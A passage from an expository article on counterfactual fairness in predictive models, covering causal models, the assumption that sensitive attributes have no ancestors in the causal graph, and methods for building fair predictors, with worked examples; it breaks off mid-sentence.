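# Counterfactual Fairness and the Assumption That Sensitive Attributes Have No Ancestors in the Causal Graph

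## What counterfactual fairness requires

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for models that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how well an applicant will do at university. A model meets the standard if each person gets the same prediction they would have got had their race, sex or other sensitive attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard. A sensitive attribute is a trait that should not influence the prediction. The definition does not specify which traits are sensitive, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether to include religion, for example.

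Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes was not enough to prove discrimination. The Court wanted evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

The running example in the 2017 paper uses data from a Law School Admission Council survey of 163 American law schools. The data include the race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and average first-year grade of 21,790 students. A school would like to predict an applicant's first-year grade from the other variables. It would also like race and sex to have no influence on the prediction, but they may already have influenced the GPA and LSAT score. On a poster for the paper, Kusner and colleagues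 list some ways this could happen. Minority students have few teachers of their own race, schools may place them in different classes, and teachers may believe they have behaviour problems.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting the race and sex columns before training a model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, tends to fail because the model can infer these attributes from the remaining columns. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) observes that an address often predicts race fairly accurately. Weak predictors can also identify an attribute when combined. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals very little about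 a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together identify it quite well.

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data can even create unfairness where there was none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Drivers of a certain race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see a car's colour but not how aggressive its driver is. If it sets prices on colour alone, it overcharges drivers of that race. It needs to know the driver's race to correct for this, because a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in someone whose group tends to buy red cars.

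### Causal models and how to compute a counterfactual

What would this applicant's LSAT score have been if the applicant had been white? The data alone don't contain an answer. Kusner and colleagues get one from a structural causal model, a tool they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of a set of equations, one for each observed variable, and each equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term, U, stands for the unobserved factors that also matter. In one of their law school models the equation for college grades is

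GPA = constant + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + noise,

and the equations for the LSAT score and the first-year grade have the same form. The noise in the GPA equation is whatever made this student's grades higher or lower than race and sex would predict.

A causal graph is a picture of these equations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows, and it is an ancestor of each of them. GPA, LSAT and first-year grade are all descendants of race in the law school graph. In the red-car graph, colour is a descendant of race but the accident rate is not.

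Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value, as an experimenter does when assigning a treatment at random. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, interpret "if A were true" this way, as an outside action that forces A to be true. Intervening on A is different from selecting cases where A already has that value. Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equations. With every coefficient set to 1, they are Z = noise, A = Z + noise and Y = A + Z + noise, where each noise term is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Among cases with A = 1, Z averages 0.5, because cases with a higher A tend to have a higher Z, and so Y averages 1.5. If an experimenter forces A to 1, Z still averages 0 and Y averages 1. The difference in Y comes entirely from Z, which is a cause of both A and Y.

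With interventions in hand, a counterfactual for a particular person takes three steps:

1. *Abduction*: work out which values of the noise terms fit what we observe about this person.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for the sensitive attribute with the other value.
3. *Prediction*: keep the noise terms from the first step and recompute everything downstream.

Computing the counterfactual prediction for a Black law school applicant means estimating the noise behind their GPA and LSAT score, setting race to white, and running the causal model's equations forward to get the GPA and LSAT score they would have had. The predictor then makes its prediction from those values.

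### The definition

Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the other observed features, Y for the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction of it. Kusner and colleagues define $\hat{Y}$ as counterfactually fair if, whatever values x and a we observe for a person's X and A,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid \text{evidence}) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid \text{evidence})$$

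for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A could take.

Both sides have the same evidence after the bar, namely that the actual person has features x and attribute a. Abduction works from this evidence. The subscript marks the action step. A ← a leaves the attribute as it is, so the left side is the distribution of the person's actual prediction, while A ← a′ changes the attribute. The (U) indicates that the noise terms are the same in both worlds. The probability comes from these terms, since the evidence may not determine them exactly.

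For example, suppose the sensitive attribute A is 0 or 1 and the only feature is X = 2A + e, where e is noise. For a person with A = 0 and X = 3, abduction gives e = 3. Changing A to 1 while keeping e fixed gives X = 2 + 3 = 5. A model that predicts 0.5X gives this person 1.5 in the actual world and 2.5 in the counterfactual one, so it is not counterfactually fair. A model that predicts 0.5e gives 1.5 in both.

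Nobody observes e, but anyone who knows A and X can compute it as X − 2A. The fair model is therefore 0.5X − A, which needs A as an input. The same is true in the red-car insurance example. Kusner and colleagues prove that if the equations in that example are linear, ordinary least-squares regression of accidents on both colour and race recovers a multiple of the hidden aggressiveness and is fair, while regression on colour alone is not. This result depends on the graph, because if race had its own effect on accidents, the same regression would include that effect in its predictions.

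A second person has A = 1 and the same X = 3. On this model, 2 of their 3 points came from A, so e = 1 and the fair model predicts 0.5, against 1.5 for the first person. The two have the same visible record but get different predictions because of their group. Counterfactual fairness allows this, though it would be natural to call it discrimination, because the definition compares each person only with a counterfactual version of themselves, not with someone else who has the same features.

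Restatements of the definition can easily lose this point. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), for instance, describes the counterfactual as a change of group "while keeping all other non-protected attributes constant". Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what A does not cause. The two versions give opposite results in the example above. If X stays at 3 while A changes from 0 to 1, 0.5X passes, as would any model that ignores A, but 0.5X − A fails because it drops from 1.5 to 0.5.

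More careful restatements keep the recomputation. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) includes the new value of X in the definition. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of getting a loan. Changing only the gender label on his file doesn't show whether the chance would have been 60% for a woman, because gender also influences other entries in the file.

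### What the definition leaves open

The arithmetic was easy because the equation X = 2A + e is a strong assumption. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses that such an equation gives a person one noise term that stays the same whatever A is. If the person would have had a different e under A = 1, X might have been 4 or 7, and 0.5X − A would no longer be fair. No experiment can show whether e would have changed, since nobody ever sees the same person at both values of A. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, quotes its warning that the untestable parts of such a model are provisional conjectures.

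The formula also leaves some room for interpretation. When the evidence doesn't determine the noise, each side is an average over all the people who fit the evidence, so the two sides can be equal even if individual predictions change. Loftus and colleagues give an example, aimed at a weaker criterion that considers only average effects, in which a model outputs A if a hidden coin lands heads and 1 − A if it lands tails. Half the people get a 1 whichever value A takes, yet every person's prediction flips when A changes. If no feature reveals the coin, both sides of the formula also equal one half, so the model satisfies a literal reading of the definition. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call the definition ambiguous between a requirement on every individual and a requirement on averages. They conclude that the individual reading was probably intended, which seems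 right, given that Kusner and colleagues describe their definition as individual-level. The ambiguity doesn't affect the numerical example, because A and X together determine e.

The formula does not include Y, the actual outcome, such as whether a client defaults on a loan. It constrains $\hat{Y}$, the prediction or the lender's decision. Suppose that some employers are prejudiced, so that A affects who has a job, and having a job affects who defaults. A model that predicted every default correctly would then be unfair by this definition, because some of those defaults would not have happened had A been different. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence and regard it as the way to stop a model from reproducing past discrimination. They also concede that a bank may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that don't match the chance of repayment when the bank is not to blame for the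 difference. The definition does not require accuracy either, so a model that predicts the same grade for every applicant is counterfactually fair but useless.

### Group measures and the no-ancestor assumption

Most other fairness criteria compare groups, and one can check them from a table of A, Y and $\hat{Y}$ without any causal model. Three of them matter here:

- *Demographic parity*: predictions have the same distribution in every group.
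- *Equalized odds*: predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome.
- *Calibration*: outcomes have the same distribution in every group among people with the same prediction.

Demographic parity would require the law school's predicted grades to have the same distribution among Black and white applicants. Equalized odds would require the same distribution among Black and white students who went on to earn the same grade. Calibration would mean that students with the same predicted grade go on to earn similar grades whatever their race. Equalized odds and calibration can both hold only in special cases, such as when prediction is perfect or the outcome is unrelated to A.

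In the law school and red-car graphs, no arrow points into race or sex. But *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents a graph for a reoffending risk score where birthplace is a confounder, much like Z in the three equations earlier.

The no-ancestor assumption says that the sensitive attribute is a root node, meaning that nothing else in the causal graph causes it. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) justify it in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* by noting that education and salary cannot cause a person's sex. The assumption determines which features a fair model can safely use, even when much of the graph is unknown. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show that a version of it, combined with independent noise terms, implies that one group's counterfactuals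 have the same distribution as the other group's actual data.

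## How a model is made to give the same prediction

The most direct way to stop a prediction from changing with A is to compute it only from variables that A does not affect, which are the non-descendants of A in the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues prove that any such predictor is counterfactually fair.

The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Let W be any non-descendant of A. The abduction step infers the noise terms from the person's actual record, so they are the same whichever value A is then set to. The action step replaces only A's equation. In the prediction step, the new value of A could affect W only through a chain of arrows from A to W, and none exists. W therefore keeps its value whatever the noise terms are, and so does any function of non-descendants of A.

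Applying this lemma requires knowing only which variables are descendants of A. A doesn't have to be a root node. If it has causes, they are non-descendants, so the lemma allows a model to use them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, 0.5X − A is fair even though it uses both A and a descendant of A, because it equals 0.5e. The noise term e is not a descendant of A, since nothing in the model causes it. Most practical methods try to estimate e.

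### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a fair predictor, which differ in how much of the causal model they presuppose.

Level 1 uses only the observed non-descendants of A. It needs only a rough causal ordering, but it may leave no features to work with. In the law school example, none remain because GPA and LSAT scores both descend from race.

Level 2 adds hidden variables that the analyst has some reason to believe exist. For the law school, Kusner and colleagues add a student's knowledge, K, which they assume is independent of race and sex and influences the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade. The GPA has a normal distribution around a weighted sum of K, race and sex. The LSAT score has a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, whose mean is the exponential of another weighted sum of these variables. Because the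 equations are probabilistic, two students with the same knowledge, race and sex can still get different scores.

Level 3 treats each variable as a deterministic function of its causes plus an error term. In X = 2A + e, for example, subtracting 2A from X gives the error e. Of the levels, Level 3 extracts the most information from the data and requires the strongest assumptions.

For Levels 2 and 3 they give a training procedure called FairLearning, which takes the data and a causal model as inputs:

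1. For each person in the training data, draw several samples of U from its distribution given that person's x and a. This usually takes Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation technique for distributions that have no convenient formula.
2. Replace the person's row with several copies, one for each sampled value of U.
3. Fit a predictor of Y to the enlarged dataset in the ordinary way, but let it see only U and the observed non-descendants of A.
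4. For a new person, average the predictor's output over the distribution of U given their x and a.

The fitting step has no fairness term. A and its descendants are used only as evidence about U. The outcome Y would also be good evidence about U, but Kusner and colleagues don't use it for that because a new applicant's outcome is unknown at the time of the prediction.

### What fairness cost in the law school data

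Kusner and colleagues trained four models on 80% of the law school data and tested them on the rest. The errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), which measure how far a typical prediction is from the student's real first-year grade.

| Model | What it predicts from | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | GPA and LSAT residuals | 0.918 |
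| Fair K (Level 2) | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

For Fair Add, Counterfactual Fairness predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex and keeps the residuals, the part of each score that the predictions missed. Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the Full model's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher.

They also checked how unfair the Full and Unaware models were. Assuming the Level 2 model was correct, they generated data for students with their actual race and sex, then with a different race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the Full model's predictions, and the Unaware model's somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because in the fitted causal model men and women had nearly the same GPA and LSAT scores.

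The accuracy figures come from real grades, but the unfairness figures hold only under an assumed causal model. Kusner and colleagues anticipate and reject this criticism, arguing that researchers normally assess causal methods by simulation and that validating the causal model is a separate job. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but a law school still has to validate the model. The choice of model also matters because Fair Add is not exactly fair if the Level 2 model is true. In that model, race multiplies the expected LSAT score instead of adding to it, so subtracting a group average leaves a residual whose spread still depends on race.

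### When the noise is only an estimate

The lemma applies to a predictor that takes U itself as an input, but in step 4 the applicant receives a prediction averaged over the values that U might have. With additive errors the two predictions are the same, because subtraction recovers the error exactly, but at Level 2 they can differ.

Suppose a test score is X = K + noise, where K has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1 when A = 0 and variance 3 when A = 1. Both K and the noise are normally distributed. The predictor $\hat{Y}$ = K is fair by the lemma, but nobody observes K. The best estimate of K is X/2 when A = 0 and X/4 when A = 1, since a noisier score should get less weight. A person with K = 2 and zero noise would score 2 in either group, but their prediction would be 1 if A = 0 and 0.5 if A = 1.

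Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged prediction will typically depend on A when the evidence doesn't determine U. They describe this as a difference between individuals, not within one. That is true of the predictor that takes U as an input, but in this example the averaged prediction changes for the same person, and it is the prediction that person would be given.

A mistake in the equations has a similar effect even when the noise is additive. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that if an analyst fits a fair predictor under one causal model while a different one generates the counterfactuals, the analyst computes different noise terms for the real and counterfactual records, and so makes different predictions. Suppose the analyst believes X = 2A + e but the truth is X = 3A + e. A person with A = 0 and X = 3 has e = 3, and would have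 had X = 6 with A = 1. From that counterfactual record, the analyst would compute e = 6 − 2 = 4. A model that predicts 0.5e would give this person 1.5 on the real record and 2 on the counterfactual one.

### Penalising the gap

Experts may well disagree about which causal model is right. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, respond by giving up exact fairness and training a model to be approximately fair under several candidate causal models at once. If x′ stands for the features the person would have had with attribute a′, they require

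$$|f(x, a) - f(x', a')| \le \varepsilon$$

so that the prediction moves by at most ε. When the causal model gives only a distribution for x′, the inequality has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

To train such a model, they add a penalty to the usual prediction error. For each person and each candidate causal model the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\ |f(x, a) - f(x', a')| - \varepsilon\}$$

which is zero while the gap is within ε and then grows in step with it. When x′ is uncertain, they draw many samples of it and average the penalty over them. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. They train a classifier for each of many values of λ and keep the one with the smallest λ that meets the requirement.

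They considered averaging over the candidate models instead, weighted by how probable each one is, but decided against it because the averaged prediction could be badly unfair to a particular person under every candidate. A practical advantage of their method over FairLearning is that it needs counterfactuals only during training. The finished classifier takes ordinary features and never has to estimate U.

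Russell and colleagues tested this on the law school data, using both of the earlier causal models, and on data about reoffending in Broward County, Florida, where they compared Black and white defendants under two causal models. In the law school data, prediction error rose steadily as they lowered ε. In the Florida data, their classifiers clearly beat a constant predictor even when ε was small, and approached the accuracy of an unconstrained model as ε grew. But they accepted a classifier if it met the requirement for 95% of individuals, so the predictions for up to 5% could change by more than ε allows.

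A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected to its claim to learn a fair predictor without knowing the true causal model. The method still needs a finite list of fully specified candidate models, and the reviewer asked where that list would come from. The objection seems fair, because the method guarantees nothing about the true model if it isn't on the list.

### Equal for each person, or equal in distribution

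When ε and δ are both zero, the condition of Russell and colleagues is stricter than the original definition because it requires a person's two predictions to be equal with probability 1. The earlier model with the hidden coin fails this condition, though it passes a literal reading of the original definition. Kusner and colleagues considered the stricter version but preferred not to adopt it, partly because a predictor that adds fresh random noise in each world would fail it, and they weren't sure that such a predictor is unfair.

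The two versions are equivalent for most models in use. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that they agree whenever the evidence about a person determines that person's actual prediction. An ordinary model computes its prediction from the recorded features, so the actual prediction is certain given those features. The counterfactual prediction can have the same distribution only if it is certain to be the same number. The two versions differ for the coin model because the coin flip is not recorded, so the recorded features don't determine the prediction.

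### Why so few predictors pass

Each additional causal model adds constraints, and Russell and colleagues observe that a predictor that is fair under every possible model must be constant. Fawkes and Evans study counterfactual invariance, which is the same property as counterfactual fairness but for any variable, sensitive or not. They find that if all the variables are discrete, then even under a single structural causal model, for almost all such models, the only invariant functions are functions of that variable's non-descendants. When every feature descends from A, as in the law school data, only constant functions remain.

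A discrete variable can respond to its causes in only finitely many ways. For example, a binary score that depends on a binary A can be always 0, always 1, equal to A, or the opposite of A. One can therefore treat the noise as a random choice among these responses and describe a causal model by listing their probabilities.

If a function f uses some descendant D of A, the probability that f changes when A changes is a polynomial in those probabilities. A polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. This one is not zero everywhere, because in some model changing A switches D between two values that give different outputs of f, while all the other features stay fixed. So f is invariant in almost no models. There are only finitely many such functions, and the union of finitely many sets with no volume also has no volume, so in almost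 every model none of these functions is invariant.

Fawkes and Evans state the result for functions of the features without A, but it also holds when A is an input, by the same argument. For any two sets of descendant features, some model in the family turns the first set under one value of A into the second set under another value, so f would have to give the same output for both.

A function of a descendant of A can sometimes be invariant to A. Suppose X = 2A + e, where A and e are both coin flips with values 0 and 1. X descends from A, and is 0 or 1 when A = 0 and 2 or 3 when A = 1. Whether X is odd or even reveals e exactly, so a function that depends only on this doesn't change with A. But this invariance is fragile, because if changing A would move a few people from 0 to 3 instead of from 0 to 2, the function would change for them.

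"Almost all" refers to volume in the space of possible models, so it doesn't tell us how likely the real world is to be one of the exceptions. Additive noise is one exception, and someone may have good reasons to assume it. The result is also about exact invariance, so a nearly additive world still allows predictors with small gaps between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. The proof covers only discrete variables, and Fawkes and Evans leave open how far it extends to continuous ones. The result does rule out getting a useful, exactly fair predictor from descendants of A without some assumption about how each person's noise carries over between worlds.

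### Combining the actual and counterfactual records

One way to use descendants is to relax the requirement. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women tended to apply for more competitive courses. Someone who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own can hold it at its actual value when computing the counterfactual. The model may then use the choice of course, although it is a descendant of sex. Kusner and colleagues call this path-dependent counterfactual fairness, because it forbids A's influence only along paths judged unfair.

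Other methods keep the full requirement and use both the person's actual features and their counterfactual ones. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, sample a person's noise u and use it to compute the features that person would have had under every other value of A. They then combine the actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, one that ignores the order of its inputs, such as the average. The predictor receives only this combination and u. In the example where X = 2A + e, a person with A = 0 and X = 3 has a counterfactual X of 5, and the average is 4. If they had belonged to the other group, the two values would be swapped and the average would still be 4.

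They prove that any predictor trained this way is exactly fair. The proof avoids the result of Fawkes and Evans by assuming that the causal model is known and that the actual and counterfactual records give the same u. Under those assumptions, however, the average contains only information already in the noise. Here it is always e + 1. So in theory this method is a more convenient form of Level 3.

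In their experiments Zuo and colleagues did not write down equations. They learned the causal model with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden variables and then reconstructs it. They measured unfairness as the average absolute gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. On a dataset of American adults, with sex as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome, one of their two autoencoders gave these results:

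| Method | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Training on added counterfactual records | 80.5% | 0.185 |
| Penalty on the gap | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| Symmetric combination | 79.3% | 0.016 |
| Non-descendants only | 78.6% | zero by construction |

According to the theorem, the gap should be zero, and 0.016 is close. But on the law school data, the method only halved the gap with one autoencoder, from 0.135 to 0.066. With the other, it reduced the gap from 0.134 to 0.108, and the penalty method did slightly better. Zuo and colleagues describe their method as achieving perfect fairness, which is true of the theorem but not of these measurements. The measured gaps are probably above zero because the network recovers slightly different noise from the counterfactual record than from the actual one.

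Silva warns against treating a mathematical construct as a real hidden cause, a mistake Silva calls very common and admits to having made. A network may find variables that are independent of sex and reconstruct the data well, but that are not the factors that would stay the same if a person's sex were different.

Another method combines predictions instead of features. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, apply the most accurate unconstrained predictor to the actual and the counterfactual record, then average the two outputs, weighting each by the share of the population with that value of A. They prove that no exactly fair predictor is more accurate than this average, given two assumptions. The first is that A is independent of U, which would fail if some unobserved factor influenced both A and the features. The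 second is that X and A together determine U, and because of this assumption the result on constant predictors does not apply to the method.

Making predictions fair increases the expected squared error by the variance of A times the average squared difference between a person's expected outcomes under the two values of A, with the noise held fixed. Suppose Y = X = 2A + e and the two groups are of equal size. The variance of A is 0.25 and the difference is 2, so the error increases by 0.25 × 4 = 1. This matches the error of the fair predictor, e + 1, which misses every outcome by exactly 1.

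If the estimated counterfactual features are off by at most ε, and the predictor changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then the average gap between the actual and counterfactual predictions is at most Lε. A slightly wrong causal model therefore causes only a small gap if the predictor is smooth. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the fairness requirement from single predictions to methods that output a set of plausible outcomes.

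### Matching people within levels of a hidden variable

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) work at Level 2 and handle the noise differently. In their example, V is a student's ability, which is independent of gender. The features X are coursework results, which depend on ability, gender and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. The paper assumes that X and gender together determine V exactly, but they do not determine the chance events. To compute a counterfactual, the method recovers V, changes the gender and draws new coursework results at random from students of the other gender with the same V.

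The counterfactual prediction now has the same distribution as the predictions for real students of the other gender with the same ability. Counterfactual fairness is therefore equivalent to demographic parity conditional on V, which means that predictions for students of equal ability have the same distribution in each group.

The most accurate predictor that meets this condition has an explicit formula. Let f* be the best unconstrained predictor, $F_{v,s}$ the cumulative distribution of its predictions in group s at ability v, and $w_s$ the share of group s in the population. Then the fair prediction is

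$$f_0(x, s) = \sum_{s'} w_{s'}\, F_{v,s'}^{-1}\big(F_{v,s}(f^*(x, s))\big)$$

The inner part ranks the student's prediction among those for students of the same group and ability. The outer part looks up the prediction at that rank in every group and averages the results. If the median prediction at some level of ability is 70 for one group and 60 for another of equal size, a student at the median of either group gets 65.

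The method avoids the result of Fawkes and Evans by assuming that V is exactly recoverable and by using a weaker notion of sameness. Chance events are redrawn in the counterfactual world, so only the distribution of predictions has to match. A student's own prediction can change, even if their gender stays the same. Generali Lince and colleagues consider this desirable because they don't think a counterfactual should repeat one student's bad luck. However, it makes the definition less individual than the original.

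In practice, Generali Lince and colleagues divide ability into intervals and match ranks within each one. They prove that unfairness then shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for a sample of n people, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. They also prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate. In the law school data, with knowledge estimated as in Fair K, their method's error was 5.4% above the unconstrained model's, compared with 8.6% for Fair K, and less than 1% of the original unfairness remained. When they estimated the hidden variable with an autoencoder instead, the error was almost unchanged but 20% of the unfairness remained. They warn that bias can persist if the estimate of V is poor or still carries information about the sensitive attribute.

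### Matching ranks over time

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the system makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the data it receives next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies PowerED, a programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, a system chose whether a patient got a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor, based on data such as the patient's reported pain. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. Even without data on ethnicity, a system could therefore underestimate their pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

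Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing observed causes the sensitive attribute, and that each measurement is a strictly increasing function of a single noise term once the attribute, the previous measurements and the previous action are fixed. A higher noise value then means a higher score whatever the attribute, so people keep their rank. A patient at the 80th percentile of pain scores for their own group would have been at the 80th percentile for the other group. The method uses the other group's score at that percentile as the patient's counterfactual score, and repeats this each week using the counterfactual history so far. The decision rule takes as input a patient's estimated scores under every value of the attribute, and this list is the same whichever value is the real one.

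This assumption allows for more than additive noise does, since a group difference can be larger for high scores than for low ones. It is still strong, as an example from Silva shows. Suppose scores have a standard normal distribution in both groups, and the scores a person would get under the two values of A have correlation ρ. For someone who scored 1, the counterfactual score has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Rank matching always returns 1, which is right only if ρ = 1, and the data look the same for every ρ. The method therefore avoids the result on constant predictors by relying on an assumption that no dataset can confirm.

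In simulations where the assumption held and the true counterfactuals were known, Zhang and colleagues found that their method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, and that it became fairer with more data. They also applied it to the records of 207 PowerED patients and estimated how often the chosen call would change if a patient's attribute were different. For ethnicity, the call would have changed in 46% of decisions when the system was given the attribute, 17% when it was not, and 10% with rank matching. For sex, leaving the attribute out did better than rank matching, at 6% against 9%.

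Random choices earned nearly the same reward as the best policy, so little can be learned from the data about how much reward is lost by requiring this fairness. Nobody observes a patient's real counterfactual pain scores, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the fairness percentages from scores estimated by rank matching, the method under test. These percentages therefore can't be used to detect whether the method is wrong to assume that patients would keep their rank.

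## What it means for a sensitive attribute to have no ancestors

In most of the causal graphs described so far, no arrow points into A. Someone who draws such a graph could be making any of these claims:

- *No recorded cause*: none of the variables in the data causes A.
- *No hidden common cause*: no unrecorded factor causes both A and another variable in the model.
- *Ancestral closure*: the protected set, meaning all the attributes that the analyst treats as sensitive, contains every ancestor of its members.

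Any of these claims can be true when another is false, though researchers often treat them as the same. Suppose the town where people grew up influenced both their religion and their schooling. If a survey left out the town, religion may have no recorded cause, but it shares a hidden cause with schooling. If the survey included the town, religion has a recorded cause, and the town is no longer a hidden one. Ancestral closure also depends partly on which attributes the analyst chooses to protect. If the analyst protects both religion and the town, the protected set may be closed even though religion has a cause.

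A can still have causes under each of these claims. For example, chance events at conception determine a child's sex. A structural causal model puts such events into A's noise term, which causes no problem as long as they don't separately affect anything else in the model.

### Who assumes what, and why

Neither the definition of counterfactual fairness nor the lemma about non-descendants depends on any of these claims. But Kusner and colleagues rule out hidden common causes in their examples. In their additive law school model, they assume that the errors in GPA and LSAT are independent of race and sex, though the two errors may be correlated with each other. They also model 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014. In that model, race and a hidden factor labelled "criminality", which is assumed to be independent of race, influence whether the police frisk, search or arrest the man.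 Kusner and colleagues offer the police model as an illustration and don't claim it has a solid theoretical basis.

In their 2022 paper on partly known graphs, Zuo and colleagues assume throughout that there are no hidden common causes, because the algorithms they use to learn graphs from data work poorly otherwise. For their main result, on which features are safe to use, they also assume that A has no recorded cause. They support this assumption by noting that education and salary can't cause sex, and with an argument based on closure. If religion is sensitive and place of origin influences it, then place of origin should be sensitive too, so they conclude that A will be a root node in most cases. This doesn't quite follow, because place of origin still causes religion after both are protected, so religion is still not a root node. Closure guarantees only that no arrow enters the protected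 set from outside.

Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing confounds the protected attribute A with the features or the outcome. They consider this reasonable because other variables in the specified model typically don't cause A. However, an analyst can make that true of any model by leaving out the causes of A, and an omitted cause can still affect both A and the features. Fawkes and colleagues use the term "ancestral closure" to mean both that A has no observed cause and that it shares no hidden cause with another variable. They argue that this assumption makes sense in many settings, since nothing could be said to cause someone's gender, or many disabilities.

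Education can't cause a person's sex or race because it comes later in life, and the same is true of anything else that happens in adulthood. This argument from timing is much weaker for religion and disability, which people can acquire as adults. It also can't rule out hidden common causes, which could come before both A and the features. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) lists the absence of hidden common causes among the usual assumptions of causal fairness research, and calls this assumption "particularly deceitful" because such causes are hard to test for and correct for.

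### Leaving a cause of A unprotected

Suppose religion, A, is the only protected attribute and birthplace, G, influences it. Half the population was born in region 0 and half in region 1. The probability of having religion 1 is 0.8 for people born in region 1 and 0.2 for people born in region 0. A model predicts 10G, so it gives everyone born in region 1 a score of 10 and everyone else 0.

The model is counterfactually fair because birthplace is not a descendant of religion. A person born in region 1 gets 10 and would have got 10 with the other religion too, since changing their religion would not change where they were born. But people with religion 1 average 8, because 80% of them come from region 1, while people with religion 0 average 2. An institution could therefore use birthplace to disadvantage one religion and still meet the standard.

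*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* calls this kind of gap the spurious effect, which is the difference that remains between two groups when everyone's A is set to the same value. If we set everyone's religion to 0, the people who actually have religion 1 still average 8 and the others still average 2, so the whole gap of 6 is spurious. "Spurious" means only that A did not cause the gap, which can still be real and harmful. The paper finds a positive spurious effect on COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending, for African-American defendants compared with all others.

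Now suppose birthplace is also protected. The counterfactual can then change a person's religion, birthplace or both, and the prediction must stay the same in every case. The model 10G fails, because someone born in region 1 would have got 0 if they had been born in region 0. If birthplace and religion are the only features, a model can satisfy the requirement by giving everyone the same score, but this may make it less accurate. If the outcome is 10G, the original model was always right, whereas the best constant prediction, 5, is wrong by 5 for everybody.

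A model can do better with more features. Suppose it also has a test score T = 10G + e, where e is independent of birthplace and religion. If religion is the only protected attribute, the model can use T directly, because religion doesn't affect T. If birthplace is also protected, the model can subtract 10G from T and use e. The average of e is the same in both religious groups, so the gap disappears.

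The right protected set depends on why birthplace matters. If G were the region where people live now and region 1 flooded more often, few people would object to a home insurer charging more there, even though one religious group would pay more on average. But if a university favoured applicants born in region 1 for no good reason, it would look a lot like religious discrimination, even though the numbers could be identical to those in the insurance case.

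### When nobody recorded the cause

Now suppose G is missing from the data. An analyst who sees only religion A and the test score T draws a graph with a single arrow from A to T. The two religious groups' average scores differ by 6 points, so the analyst concludes that religion 1 adds 6 points to a person's score. To remove this supposed effect, the analyst uses T − 6A, which has the same average in both groups.

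In reality, religion has no effect on T. If a person with religion 0 had instead had religion 1, T would have been the same, but the adjusted score would have been 6 lower. The unadjusted score is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but the adjusted score is not, because the analyst corrected for an effect that didn't exist.

A closer look at the data might show that simple subtraction doesn't fit, because the two groups' adjusted scores have different distributions. But the analyst could fix this without discovering G. Silva points out that for any continuous feature X, whatever its distribution in each group, one can write

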